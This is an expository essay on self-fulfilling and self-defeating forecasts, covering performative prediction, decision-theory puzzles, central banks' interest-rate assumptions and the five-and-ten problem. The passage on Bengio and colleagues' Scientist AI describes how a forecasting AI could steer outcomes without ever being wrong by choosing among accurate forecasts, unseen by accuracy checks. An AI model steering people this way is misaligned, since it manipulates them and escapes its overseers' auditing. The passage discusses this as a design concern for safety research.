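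A forecaster can also do the randomizing. If it reports 70% for five in seven patients, chosen at random, and slightly over 70% for the rest, the unit treats only the rest. The reports average 70% and 70% of the patients die, so the reports are accurate on average, but each is far from that patient's risk.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect the data. This is consistent with the table because the proof draws on outcome indistinguishability, which roughly requires that a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from random draws from the forecasts. A test that couldn't distinguish 70% from slightly more than 70% would pass the randomized reports. Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the unit, both ways of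 making the 70% forecast accurate result in 70% of the patients dying, when extra care for everyone would reduce that to 20%.

### When several forecasts are correct

A newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If the forecast is 50% or more, many withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would therefore be correct if published. Continuity is sufficient for a correct forecast to exist, but it isn't necessary, since the chance of a run jumps at a forecast of 50% here and there are still two fixed points.

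A correct forecast of p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both forecasts. The newspaper therefore can't use accuracy to choose between them, although one of them will probably ruin the bank. If the chance of a run were 20% when depositors were calm and 95% when they panicked, the losses would be 0.16 and 0.0475, so accuracy would favour the forecast more likely to ruin the bank.

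This is a simplified version of an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, whose response function is continuous:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are correct, but the 60% forecast is unstable. A forecast of 65% leads to a chance of about 66%, and a forecast of 55% leads to about 54%, so a model retrained on the results drifts towards 90% if it starts above 60% and towards 10% if it starts below.

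Two researchers posting on the AI Alignment Forum as Rubi and Johannes raise the same difficulty for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. If investors trust it completely, they will buy when it forecasts that share prices will rise and sell when it forecasts that they will fall, so either forecast would come true. We would like the oracle to pick the forecast that is better for humanity, but then its designers have to give it good values, which they had hoped to avoid by building a system that only makes predictions. An agent that both forecasts and acts already needs preferences over outcomes to choose an action. It can also use them to choose between correct forecasts, provided it recognizes that it is making a choice, not discovering a fact about the bank.

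### Stable and optimal forecasts

Researchers on performative prediction distinguish two targets for a forecaster. Let L(F, P) be the expected loss of forecast F when outcomes follow the distribution P. In the terms introduced by Perdomo and others in 2020, a forecast F* is performatively stable if

F* = argmin over F of L(F, P(Y | do(F*)))

and performatively optimal if

F* = argmin over F of L(F, P(Y | do(F)))

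The stability condition holds the outcomes fixed as F* made them while the forecaster considers other forecasts, whereas the optimality condition lets the outcomes change with each forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true probabilities get the best expected score.

The unit's 70% forecast is optimal but not stable, because with a death rate of 90%, the best forecast would be 90%. In the simple bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both stable.

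The forecast with the lowest expected loss can differ from the stable forecast, even if forecasts have little influence and there is only one fixed point. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 24% plus a fifth of whatever the newspaper forecasts. The only stable forecast is 30%, since 24% + 6% = 30%, and its expected Brier loss is 0.210. If the newspaper publishes 23.3% instead, the chance falls to 28.7% and the expected loss to 0.207. This forecast is about 5 points too low, but the lower chance of a run makes the outcome slightly easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

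Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability and optimality do not imply each other in general. They consider optimality usually more desirable, because it gives the lowest loss, but harder to achieve. A forecaster can check that a model is stable by looking only at the outcomes that model produces, but to check that it is optimal, the forecaster must compare it with every other model on the outcomes each would produce.

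Oesterheld and colleagues prefer probability forecasts to be stable, so that a reader can take the number at face value. A depositor deciding how much cash to keep at home needs to know that the chance of a run is 28.7%, and a published figure of 23.3% misleads her regardless of its score. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prediction markets tend towards fixed points if each trader is small, because a small trader can hardly affect the outcome and so profits by betting on it as it is.

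### Forecasting conditional on the action

Boeken and colleagues avoid the unit's problem by changing what the forecast is about. In their example, a government introduces social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Any forecast is therefore wrong, because the outbreak happens only when its forecast chance is one half or less.

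Suppose the forecaster instead gives two probabilities of an outbreak, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and the government picks the action with the lower figure. It introduces distancing and there is no outbreak. Both figures are correct whichever action the government takes. Climate scientists use the same approach when they forecast temperatures separately for several scenarios of future pollution.

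The forecast affects the outbreak only through the government's action A, so

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance, and their Theorem 1 gives the condition under which a forecaster can rely on it. Suppose the forecaster knows only the causal graph (a diagram of which variables may affect which), not how strong the effects are. Then a correct conditional forecast exists for every system that fits the graph if and only if A blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome.

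One way a forecast can still affect the outcome is directly. If patients stop eating after hearing a grim forecast, the forecast changes their risk whatever care they get.

The other is a hidden common cause of the action and the outcome. Suppose nurses sometimes arrange extra care because a patient looks worse than the records suggest. A forecast of 90% is enough to explain why a patient got extra care, but if the forecast was 20%, a nurse has probably seen something alarming. Among patients who get extra care, the risk then depends on the forecast, even though the forecast has no direct effect on the patient.

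The theorem guarantees a correct forecast across all systems that fit the graph, so a particular system may have one without meeting the condition. The bank, for example, doesn't meet it but has two correct forecasts. Conditioning on the agent's own action doesn't help much with the bank, because the forecast affects the outcome through depositors. A central bank could forecast the chance of a run with and without an emergency loan, but depositors would react to those forecasts too if it published them. It would have to treat publication as one of its actions and forecast the result of each thing it might publish.

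A forecaster can also try to reduce the forecast's effect on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasts with horizons so short that new policies could hardly change the result. Rubi and Johannes discuss another proposal, which is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. For the intensive-care patients, that forecast is 90%. It is an inaction forecast, where inaction means keeping the figure hidden.

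This doesn't always remove the fixed-point problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose AI systems forecast the price of semiconductors. Each system assumes that nobody will see its forecast but people will see the other's. Each therefore responds to the other's forecast, and the two agree only on a forecast that is correct when people see it.

### Choices that undermine themselves

An agent's expectations about its own choice can be self-defeating, as the unit's forecasts are. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen which city to wait in, using an appointment book that predicts where people will be. The man will die if he is in that city.

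Suppose that life is worth 10 to him, the journey costs 1 and the book is never wrong. Let t be his credence that he will travel. Since the book is accurate, t is also his credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo. The causal expected utilities are

EU(stay) = 10t

EU(travel) = 10(1 − t) − 1 = 9 − 10t

If he is sure he will stay, travelling looks better by 9 to 0. If he is sure he will travel, staying looks better by 10 to −1. The two are equal when 20t = 9, so he is indifferent when his credence that he will travel is 45%. As in the unit, the only self-consistent answer is a mixture.

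The usual weighted average for a policy forecast can also go wrong in this example. If the man is 45% confident that he will travel, his causal forecasts give him a 45% chance of surviving if he stays and a 55% chance if he travels. The weighted average is 0.55 × 45% + 0.45 × 55% = 49.5%. But the book is never wrong, so he will certainly die. To forecast what will happen, he has to use the evidential probabilities of survival, which are zero for both cities. A causal theorist can accept this and still use the causal forecasts to choose.

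Jeffrey proposed a test for choices of this kind. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the assumption that the agent has finally decided on it:

EU(A | decide on A) ≥ EU(B | decide on A), for every alternative B

The test separates deciding from doing, because something could still prevent the agent from doing what it decided. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who has decided on it will think the opaque box is probably empty, and taking both still gives $1,000 more. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on it expects the million to be there and would gain $1,000 by taking both. Jeffrey could therefore recommend taking both boxes without giving up evidential probabilities.

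Supporters of taking one box object that the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem is taking both boxes, which usually leaves people with $1,000. An act passes the test if an agent who had decided on it would not want to change the decision, regardless of how well people who make that decision do. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor travelling passes, so the agent can't use the test to choose between them.

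### Deliberation as gradual adjustment

Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, treated deliberation as a process that may settle on a mixture. The agent starts with some credence for each act and calculates the expected utilities. It then raises its credence in the acts that look better than its present mixture, recalculates, and continues until nothing changes. One of his rules for the adjustment is

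new P(A) = [k P(A) + gain(A)] / [k + total gain]

Here gain(A) is the amount by which A's expected utility exceeds the average for the current mixture, or zero if it doesn't, and k measures how cautiously the agent changes its mind.

Suppose the man starts with a 20% credence that he will travel, and k is 10. Staying is worth 2 and travelling 7, so the average weighted by his credences is 3 and travelling has a gain of 4. His credence rises to (10 × 0.2 + 4)/(10 + 4), or about 43%, then to 44% at the next step, and continues towards 45%. If k is 1, he overreacts, and his credence jumps from 20% to 84%, drops to 11%, and ends up swinging between about 10% and 88%, much as the unit's forecasts swing across the cut-off. The rule is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but an agent who adjusts too quickly may never reach it.

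One objection is that reaching equilibrium doesn't settle what the man should do, since he can't be 45% in Aleppo. Some causal theorists answer that both acts are equally good at that point, so he may pick either. But as soon as he picks one and becomes confident he'll do it, the other looks better again.

He could instead toss a coin weighted to send him to Aleppo 45% of the time. If the book can't predict the toss and sends Death to Aleppo with the same 45% probability, the man really does have a 49.5% chance of surviving. If it can predict the toss, he dies anyway.

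The equilibrium also seems to give too little weight to the cost of the journey. If travelling cost 8 instead of 1, the equilibrium would be at a credence of 10%, where staying and travelling would still count as equally good. Many people think he should stay, because he will die in either city and might as well avoid the cost. Evidential decision theory agrees, valuing staying at 0 and travelling at −8. A causal theorist will reply that evidential decision theory treats the man's choice of city as if it put Death there.

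Another difficulty is that the result can depend on where deliberation starts. Suppose that instead of Death, a doctor who can save the man's life will be waiting wherever the book predicts. Staying is now worth 10(1 − t), and travelling is worth 10t − 1, again subtracting 1 for the trip. Both acts are ratifiable. If the man's initial credence that he will travel is above 55%, he becomes surer of it, travels, and gets 9. If it is below 55%, he stays and gets 10.

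This case resembles the bank run, except that the same person makes the forecast and the choice. He can calculate both results before he begins adjusting his credences, and see that staying would be better. It is disputed whether that entitles him to become confident that he will stay. If a causal theorist thinks he will probably travel, he has evidence that the doctor is in Aleppo, and wishing the doctor were in Damascus doesn't change that.

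An informal forum post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, goes further and recommends choosing the more productive belief when either belief would make itself true. For example, somebody who believes they can improve may practise and improve, while somebody who doubts it may not try. The advice is sound only if holding the belief really would make it true. A commenter objects that people can accurately predict that they will stay in bed while wishing they would get up, so accurate self-prediction is not the same as control.

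### Choosing which forecast to release

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit rules for cases with several correct forecasts or none. In its proposed system, Scientist AI, a trained Predictor estimates probabilities, and a layer of ordinary code called the Scaffold determines what to release.

The Predictor treats a released forecast as an intervention. For any number q, it has to be able to estimate the probability of an outcome y, given information x, if the system releases q. In the paper's terms, a forecast meets the "performative prediction consistency constraint" if

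q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is the same fixed-point condition as before, with the Predictor's estimates in place of the true probabilities.

The Predictor gives a definite estimate for every q, even when no q satisfies the equation. For the intensive-care patients, it would estimate a 90% risk if the system releases a forecast of 70% and a 20% risk if it releases 71%. The Scaffold, rather than the Predictor, then searches for a fixed point, a q that satisfies the equation.

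If several forecasts would each be accurate if released, Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is a lower predicted chance of a harmful event that the designers have specified. Under this criterion, if the event is a bank run and forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be accurate if released, the Scaffold releases the 10% forecast.

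They also describe a case with a much wider choice of forecasts. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the forecast sets the probability that it goes up, so any forecast from 25% to 75% is correct. A forecaster that always said 75% would push the number steadily upwards without ever being wrong. Checking the accuracy of its forecasts would not reveal the steering, which is why the choice should be visible.

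If no fixed point exists, the Scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation. This works badly for the intensive-care unit. The gap between the forecast and the resulting death rate is 20 points at 70%, larger at any lower forecast, and over 50 points at any higher one. The Scaffold would therefore release 70%, the unit would give ordinary care, and 90% of the patients would die. The 70% forecast also minimizes the Brier loss.

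Bengio and colleagues add a Guardrail, which withholds a forecast if releasing it, rather than releasing nothing, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event too much. Suppose the harmful event is the patient's death. If the unit gives ordinary care whenever it has no forecast, the risk is 90% with or without the 70% report, so the Guardrail allows the report.

The result is different if the unit gives extra care whenever it has no forecast. The odds of death are then 9 to 1 with the report and 1 to 4 without it. That is a 36-fold increase, or about 3.6 in log-odds. A Guardrail whose threshold is below this increase withholds the report, so the patient gets extra care. The protection therefore depends on what the unit does by default. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option, and they say that cases where silence is itself risky need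 separate analysis.

If its designers ranked the criterion of least harm above accuracy, the Scaffold could also release 71%. The patients would get extra care, but only because of a forecast that was, by the Predictor's own estimate, 51 points too high. And if the unit treated two patients in seven at a forecast of 70%, then 70% would satisfy the equation exactly. The Scaffold would have no other fixed point to choose, and 70% of the patients would die.

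The Scaffold does better if the hospital drops the old rule, asks for the risk under each kind of care, makes its choice, and only then requests a policy forecast. The Scaffold can then release a forecast of 20%, which satisfies the equation.

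## How central banks forecast with their own interest rate

Many central banks set a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target such as 2%. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so people and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly. This takes time, so the bank has to act on a forecast of inflation, which it usually publishes. That forecast depends on the interest rate over the next few years, which the bank itself will choose.

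Every such forecast therefore contains an assumption about the bank's own behaviour. Galí (2010), in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, distinguishes three assumptions that banks use: the rate will stay where it is, it will follow the path financial markets expect (which economists estimate from the interest rates on loans of different lengths), or it will follow the path the bank itself expects to choose.

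The constant-rate forecast is an inaction forecast, where inaction means leaving the rate unchanged. The forecast based on the bank's own rate path is a policy forecast. The forecast based on the market's rate path assumes the policy outsiders expect, which may not be what the bank intends.

### A small example

Suppose that inflation a year from now, in percent, will be

π = 4 − 0.5(r − 2)

where r is the bank's interest rate. The rate is now 2%, and the bank's target for inflation is also 2%. On a constant rate, the bank forecasts inflation of 4%. If markets expect a rate of 3%, the forecast on the market's path is 3.5%.

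The forecast on the bank's own path depends on how the bank responds to inflation. Suppose it follows the rule

r = 2 + 1.5(π − 2)

where π is now its inflation forecast. If the bank puts the constant-rate forecast of 4% into this rule, it will set a rate of 5%, and inflation will be 2.5%. But a forecast of 2.5% calls for a rate of only 2.75%, which would lead to inflation of about 3.6%. The forecast and the rule agree only where both equations hold, which is at inflation of about 3.14% and a rate of about 3.71%. This is a fixed point, like the self-consistent forecasts for elections and bank runs.

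| Assumption about the rate | Rate | Inflation forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 2% | 4% |
| Market's path | 3% | 3.5% |
| Bank's own path, if it follows the rule | 3.71% | 3.14% |
| Bank's own path, if it does whatever the target requires | 6% | 2% |

The 3.14% forecast is correct, but it is more than a percentage point above the target. The rule raises the rate above 2% only when forecast inflation is above 2%, so it can never produce the 6% rate that would bring inflation down to 2%. A bank that responded more strongly, with a coefficient of 5 instead of 1.5, would lower inflation to 2.57%.

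### New Zealand's change in 1997

Until 1997, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand generally held both its interest rate and the exchange rate constant in its forecasts. According to *The role of the Reserve Bank's macro-model* (Hampton, 2002), it stopped because these forecasts could show inflation leaving the target range and staying outside it. In practice, the bank would change its interest rate to meet its inflation target.

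Policy can also loosen or tighten while the interest rate stays constant, because borrowers care about the real rate, which is roughly the rate they pay minus inflation. If the interest rate stays at 5% while inflation rises from 2% to 4%, the real rate falls from 3% to 1%. That encourages borrowing and pushes inflation up further, so over a long enough horizon, forecast inflation can grow without bound.

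The forecast used an interest rate that would hold only if the bank didn't respond, but other parts of the forecast, such as wages, already reflected an expectation that it would.

In 1997 the bank adopted a new model that traced the effects of events over long periods, so it could no longer ignore the consequences of holding the rate constant. Other banks' constant-rate forecasts often show inflation near its target. Hampton suspects this is because they typically stop after two years, before a constant rate has had its full effect.

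The new forecasts were "endogenous", meaning the interest rate responded to the rest of the forecast. The model raised the rate if it projected inflation to stay above the middle of the target range six to eight quarters ahead, and lowered the rate if it projected inflation to stay below. The bank chose this horizon because it thought correcting inflation faster would cause unnecessary swings in the economy.

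In March 2002, when the inflation target range was 0–3%, the model projected that the interest rate would rise by about 1.25 percentage points over eighteen months and that inflation would return towards the middle of the range. With a constant rate, inflation would have risen above 3% and stayed there. Both forecasts implied that the bank should raise its rate, but only the one with an endogenous rate suggested by how much. Hampton calls the new approach only marginally preferable.

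The bank also used the projected rate to check the rest of the forecast. If the rate seemed implausible to the governor and staff, they looked for the reason and revised either their own views or the model's assumptions. This could catch mistakes, but it also let them adjust the model until it matched what they already planned to do.

The bank was free to depart from its published path. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it cut its rate by half a point to guard against a severe world slowdown that it considered fairly unlikely. A central forecast leaves out such risks, so a bank can have good reason to depart from its path even when it still considers the forecast the most likely outcome.

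### Goodhart's comparison

The Bank of England began in the early 1990s with forecasts that assumed its interest rate would stay constant. In 1998 it added forecasts that assumed the rate would follow the path markets expected, and from August 2004 it gave these more emphasis. *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2005) examines whether this was an improvement.

Goodhart's main objection to assuming a constant rate is that often nobody expects the rate to stay constant. In 2004, for example, the US Federal Reserve was signalling that it would raise its rate at a "measured" pace. A bank that signals rises while publishing a constant-rate forecast contradicts itself. In the journal version of his paper, Goodhart (2009) connects the wider move to forecasts based on the rate path that markets expect with the gradual rises that many central banks planned in 2004–06.

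But Goodhart also thinks the constant-rate assumption disciplined the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate. The committee disliked publishing a forecast in which inflation missed its target about two years ahead. Since the forecast couldn't include later rate rises, the committee had to raise the rate straight away. Goodhart blames much of the inflation of earlier decades on central banks that did too little, too late.

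A central bank that publishes its own interest-rate path has to agree on one. This was easier in New Zealand, where the governor alone was responsible for meeting the target. Committees already find it hard to agree on today's rate, which usually involves only a few quarter-point options, and a two-year path involves far more. The economist Lars Svensson suggested that each member choose a path and the committee publish the median.

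Goodhart also reports that many central bankers feared the public would treat the path as a promise. If events then forced the bank to set a different rate, critics could accuse it of forecasting badly or breaking its word. Svensson and others reply that financial markets can understand a conditional forecast, and that New Zealand had few such problems.

The interest rate path that markets expect seems to avoid both difficulties, since the committee doesn't have to choose it and isn't committed to it. Goodhart says using it could be seen as a "brilliant compromise". But it is circular, because traders are trying to guess what the bank will do, while the bank makes its decision using a forecast that assumes their guess.

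Another problem arises when the market's path leads to the wrong inflation rate. To show this, the example needs a second year:

π = 4 − 0.3(r₁ − 2) − 0.2(r₂ − 2)

Here r₁ is this year's rate and r₂ is the rate people expect the bank to set next year. If the two are equal, this is the same as the earlier equation, and the bank can bring inflation down to 2% with a rate of 6% in both years. But if markets expect a rate of 3% next year and the bank takes that as given, it needs a rate of 8% this year. Goodhart quotes Michael Woodford, who points out that a bank would usually need an extreme change if it changed its rate for only one month and then followed the path markets expect. Changing the whole path would be more sensible, but then the bank needs a path of its own, even if it keeps that path private.

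Goodhart also tested how well market rates had predicted the Bank of England's rate between 1992 and 2004. Predictions based on government debt were more accurate than assuming no change up to about a year ahead, but less accurate after that, and the committee was mainly concerned with inflation about two years ahead. The markets had not predicted a gentle downward trend in rates, so the result may partly reflect the period he studied. Goodhart suggests using the market's path for the first two or three quarters, then a constant rate or an assumed rule. He doubts that a committee could predict its own rate better than the market beyond that point.

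### Galí's criticism of fixed paths

Galí's objection applies to both the constant rate and the market's path. In each case the forecaster fixes the path in advance, and the rate doesn't respond if inflation turns out differently.

In many central bank models, people's spending and pricing decisions depend on what they expect to happen later. Suppose people come to expect higher inflation while the bank's rate stays on a fixed path. The real interest rate falls, so they spend more, and inflation rises as they expected. An expectation of lower inflation could also have come true. The model therefore gives many inflation forecasts for the same interest-rate path, a problem economists call "indeterminacy". In Galí's model, the bank can prevent it by following a rule that raises the rate by more than one point for each point that inflation rises.

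Galí shows that a forecaster can use such rules and still produce any desired path. One method assumes that the bank normally follows the rule

i = φπ + v

where i is the interest rate and φ is greater than 1. The term v is a surprise departure from the rule, and in each period the forecaster makes it just large enough to keep the rate on the desired path. People in the model expect the surprises to average zero, so they always expect the bank to return to its usual rule.

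Two other methods replace the usual rule with one that responds to inflation and output but produces the desired interest-rate path without surprises, so people can anticipate it. All three methods give the same interest rate in every period but generally different forecasts of inflation and output.

The two-year example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank keeps its rate at 2% in both years. If people expected it to raise the rate to 5% in the second year, inflation is 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4%. If they expected the rate to stay at 2%, inflation is 4%. A forecast of what will happen "if the rate stays at 2%" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster also states what people expect the bank to do.

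Galí concludes that central banks should base forecasts on a rule for setting the interest rate, not on a fixed path for it. He sees no clear reason to use any rule except the one they actually follow, since that rule also gives the best prediction of what will happen.

A bank can answer the first part of this criticism by choosing one method and stating it. Many already use the surprise method, which gives a single forecast. But this method assumes that people keep being surprised even as policy repeatedly departs from the usual rule in the same direction, which becomes less believable the longer the departures last. The second part is harder to act on, because a committee may not have a rule that its members can write down. A bank that is still choosing its policy also needs forecasts for the policies it will reject.

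### Testing which assumption is most accurate

If a central bank knows its own intentions, its forecasts should be most accurate when they assume its own planned interest rate path, and probably least accurate when they assume a constant rate. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, tested this with forecasts from the Bank of England and the Banco Central do Brasil. Both banks regularly published two inflation forecasts at the same time, one assuming a constant rate and the other assuming the path that markets expected. Comparing these avoids the problem that some countries and periods are easier to forecast than others.

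Neither bank published forecasts based on its own interest-rate path, so Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld estimated what the Bank of England's would have been. They started with the path markets expected and added how much market expectations moved after each of the bank's decisions, including those made after the forecast. They used the differences between the bank's two published forecasts to estimate the effect on inflation and growth. They lacked the data to do the same for Brazil.

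These are the typical errors for the Bank of England, in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error), for forecasts made from 2000 onwards:

| Forecast | Constant rate | Market's path | Bank's own path (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rate, 4 quarters ahead | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| Interest rate, 8 quarters ahead | 2.43 | 2.40 | 2.34 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters ahead | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
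| Inflation, 8 quarters ahead | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Growth, 4 quarters ahead | 2.21 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| Growth, 8 quarters ahead | 2.92 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The interest-rate errors are in the expected order, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The differences between the central inflation forecasts are not significant for either bank. Three of the growth comparisons are significant, but in two of them the supposedly better assumption did worse. With so many comparisons, a few significant results would be likely even if the assumption made no difference.

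The sample is small, with 36 Bank of England forecasts for most horizons and 32 for eight quarters ahead, so the tests could easily miss a real difference. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld reply that if an effect doesn't show up in about ten years of data, it can't matter much in practice.

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts on different interest rate paths were also almost identical for the first year, because interest rates affect inflation slowly. This explains less in Brazil, where the two sets of inflation forecasts differed much more at four and five quarters ahead.

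Another possible explanation is that a better prediction of the interest rate doesn't help if the bank is wrong about how the rate affects inflation. Goodhart's point about discipline suggests a further explanation. If a committee keeps changing today's rate until the constant-rate forecast is close to the target, the constant rate may be close to the rates it plans anyway.

The estimate of the bank's own path can't show exactly what the bank expected. But the estimate uses information from later decisions, which should if anything make the path look too accurate, and the path still had no clear advantage. *Central bank forecasts of policy interest rates* examined rate paths that the central banks of Norway and Sweden actually published, and found only small differences when it compared them with market expectations.

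The results weaken the argument that a central bank should publish its own interest rate path because its forecasts will be more accurate. But when the bank chooses its rate, it still needs a forecast for each rate it is considering.

### What central banks publish now

Witmer and Jain (2026), in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper from May 2026, compare the main approaches:

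| What the bank publishes about its future rate | Central banks |
| --- | --- |
| No explicit path behind its forecasts | Canada, Japan |
| Forecasts on the market's path | Euro area, Australia, United Kingdom |
| Information about its own path, in varying detail | New Zealand, Norway, Sweden |
| Each policymaker's own rate forecast, without names | United States |

A central bank can publish one kind of forecast and use another to make its decision. The Bank of England's published forecasts still take the interest rate as given, but each quarter its staff also show the Monetary Policy Committee what could happen under other policies (Alati, Arazi and colleagues, 2025, *Tools for endogenous monetary policy analysis*).

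The staff start with a forecast that assumes a fixed interest-rate path and work out what shocks to the economy would make their model reproduce it. They discard the shocks that represent departures from the model's usual interest-rate rule. They then put a different policy into the model and rerun it with the remaining shocks. This produces a new interest-rate path and matching forecasts of inflation and output.

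Some of these policies are simple rules like the one in the small example. Others are "optimal policy projections", in which the model looks for the path that does least harm according to a formula. The formula penalizes inflation for missing its target, output for departing from what the economy can sustain, and the interest rate for changing sharply. In the small example, suppose the bank minimizes

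(π − 2)² + 0.25(r − 2)²

The best rate is then 4%, which gives inflation of 3%. The bank does not go as high as 6% because the formula penalizes large rate changes in themselves.

Alati and colleagues warn that neither tool is likely to capture how the committee really decides, and that the results can be no better than the staff's initial forecast. The comparison is still useful for seeing what each policy would achieve and testing whether it works well under different assumptions about the economy.

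The Bank of Canada doesn't publish a path for its interest rate, partly because its Governing Council decides by consensus and doesn't try to reach one on any rate beyond the current decision. Witmer and Jain think its members may be able to agree on an inflation forecast precisely because they don't have to agree on the path, since different paths can lead to the same forecast. In the two-year example, inflation is 3% if the interest rate is 4% in both years, and also if the rate is 5% in the first year and people expect it to be 2.5% in the second.

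The Federal Reserve avoids the need for agreement by publishing its policymakers' forecasts separately. But since the forecasts are anonymous, readers can't tell how any one member would respond to new events. Witmer and Jain add that the forecasts have predicted the actual rate poorly. The method would also be hard to copy in Canada, where council members don't produce forecasts of their own.

Using the market's path would be easy, but the result might not be the council's best forecast. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, made this criticism in his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting. Readers can still learn from such a forecast. If it shows inflation staying above the target, the bank probably expects to set a higher rate than the market expects. Witmer and Jain doubt that everyone would draw this conclusion.

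They also worry that people would take a published path as a promise. During the pandemic, some observers thought the Bank of Canada had committed unconditionally to low rates, and they didn't expect it to raise them when inflation accelerated. This shows that people can overlook conditions, but it is weaker evidence about how they would treat a forecast, because the bank had made an actual commitment, though a conditional one.

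A published path may also differ from what the bank expects. *Rationalizing the Bias in Central Banks' Interest Rate Projections* (Frenkel, Jung and Rülke, 2017) studied the Czech Republic, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. It found evidence that, in longer-term forecasts, their central banks considered overestimating the rate twice as bad as underestimating it by the same amount. A bank with that view has a reason to publish a path somewhat below its central expectation.

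Witmer and Jain suggest that the Bank of Canada could publish more of the material its council receives, including policy recommendations from staff and senior advisers. The bank already releases its staff's forecasts, with an interest-rate path, after five years. Releasing them sooner would give readers an interest-rate path and an inflation forecast that are consistent with each other, although some readers might mistake the staff's views for the council's.

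The bank could also publish a path for only the next six months. Witmer and Jain find that internal staff forecasts help predict changes in the rate over that period but help little beyond it. A short path would give the council less to disagree about and leave out the part that is mostly guesswork. But readers wouldn't know what interest rate the bank had assumed when forecasting inflation two years ahead.

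## When an agent can deduce its own decision

A computer program's code is the rule it follows, whereas a central bank's committee may be unable to write its rule down. A program that can read its own code may therefore deduce what it will do before it has finished deciding. Its forecasts for the actions it won't take can then be badly wrong.

Most theories of choice describe an agent that is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who can ask what each button would do without asking what sort of player would press it. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. Its decision is a fact about that world, so a good enough model of the world will include it.

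P(Y | A) is undefined once the agent works out that it will not do A, as with the ideal reasoner that knows its own program. An agent that uses logic instead of probability gets useless answers, because in standard logic "if A, then Y" is true whenever A is false. Once the agent has proved that it won't do A, it can prove both that A would make it rich and that A would ruin it.

### The five-and-ten problem

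An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* gives a program for this agent that looks sensible but takes the $5.

The agent knows its own code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form

"If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y"

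where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

One would expect the search to fail, because the 5 is worth less. It succeeds because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this conditional for every statement P, even though we expect a proof to guarantee truth. For example, when P is "0 = 1", which is false, the conditional means that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, in other words, that it is consistent. A system that could prove this could also prove 0 = 1.

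Now let P be "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. My search will find it. Since 5 is more than 0, I will take the 5.
3. I will then get 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I will not take the 10, so the second half of P is also true, because its "if" is false.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true.

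By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P without assuming anything. Given enough time, its search finds the proof, and the agent takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical error. It can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10" from the environment's code, and this doesn't conflict with "if I take the 10, I get 0". Together they imply only that the agent won't take the 10. But 0 is the wrong forecast of what it would get by taking the 10, and the agent accepts that forecast only because it doesn't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual, and more thinking doesn't correct it.

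The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first. In the post's own version, someone else supplies the proof, and the agent acts on it after checking that it is valid. The supplier can therefore control what the agent does by choosing which proof to give it.

### Whether the program is to blame

Some readers think the example is rigged. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another forum post, objects that an agent of this kind isn't trying to maximize anything, because it is programmed to look for a proof of one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default.

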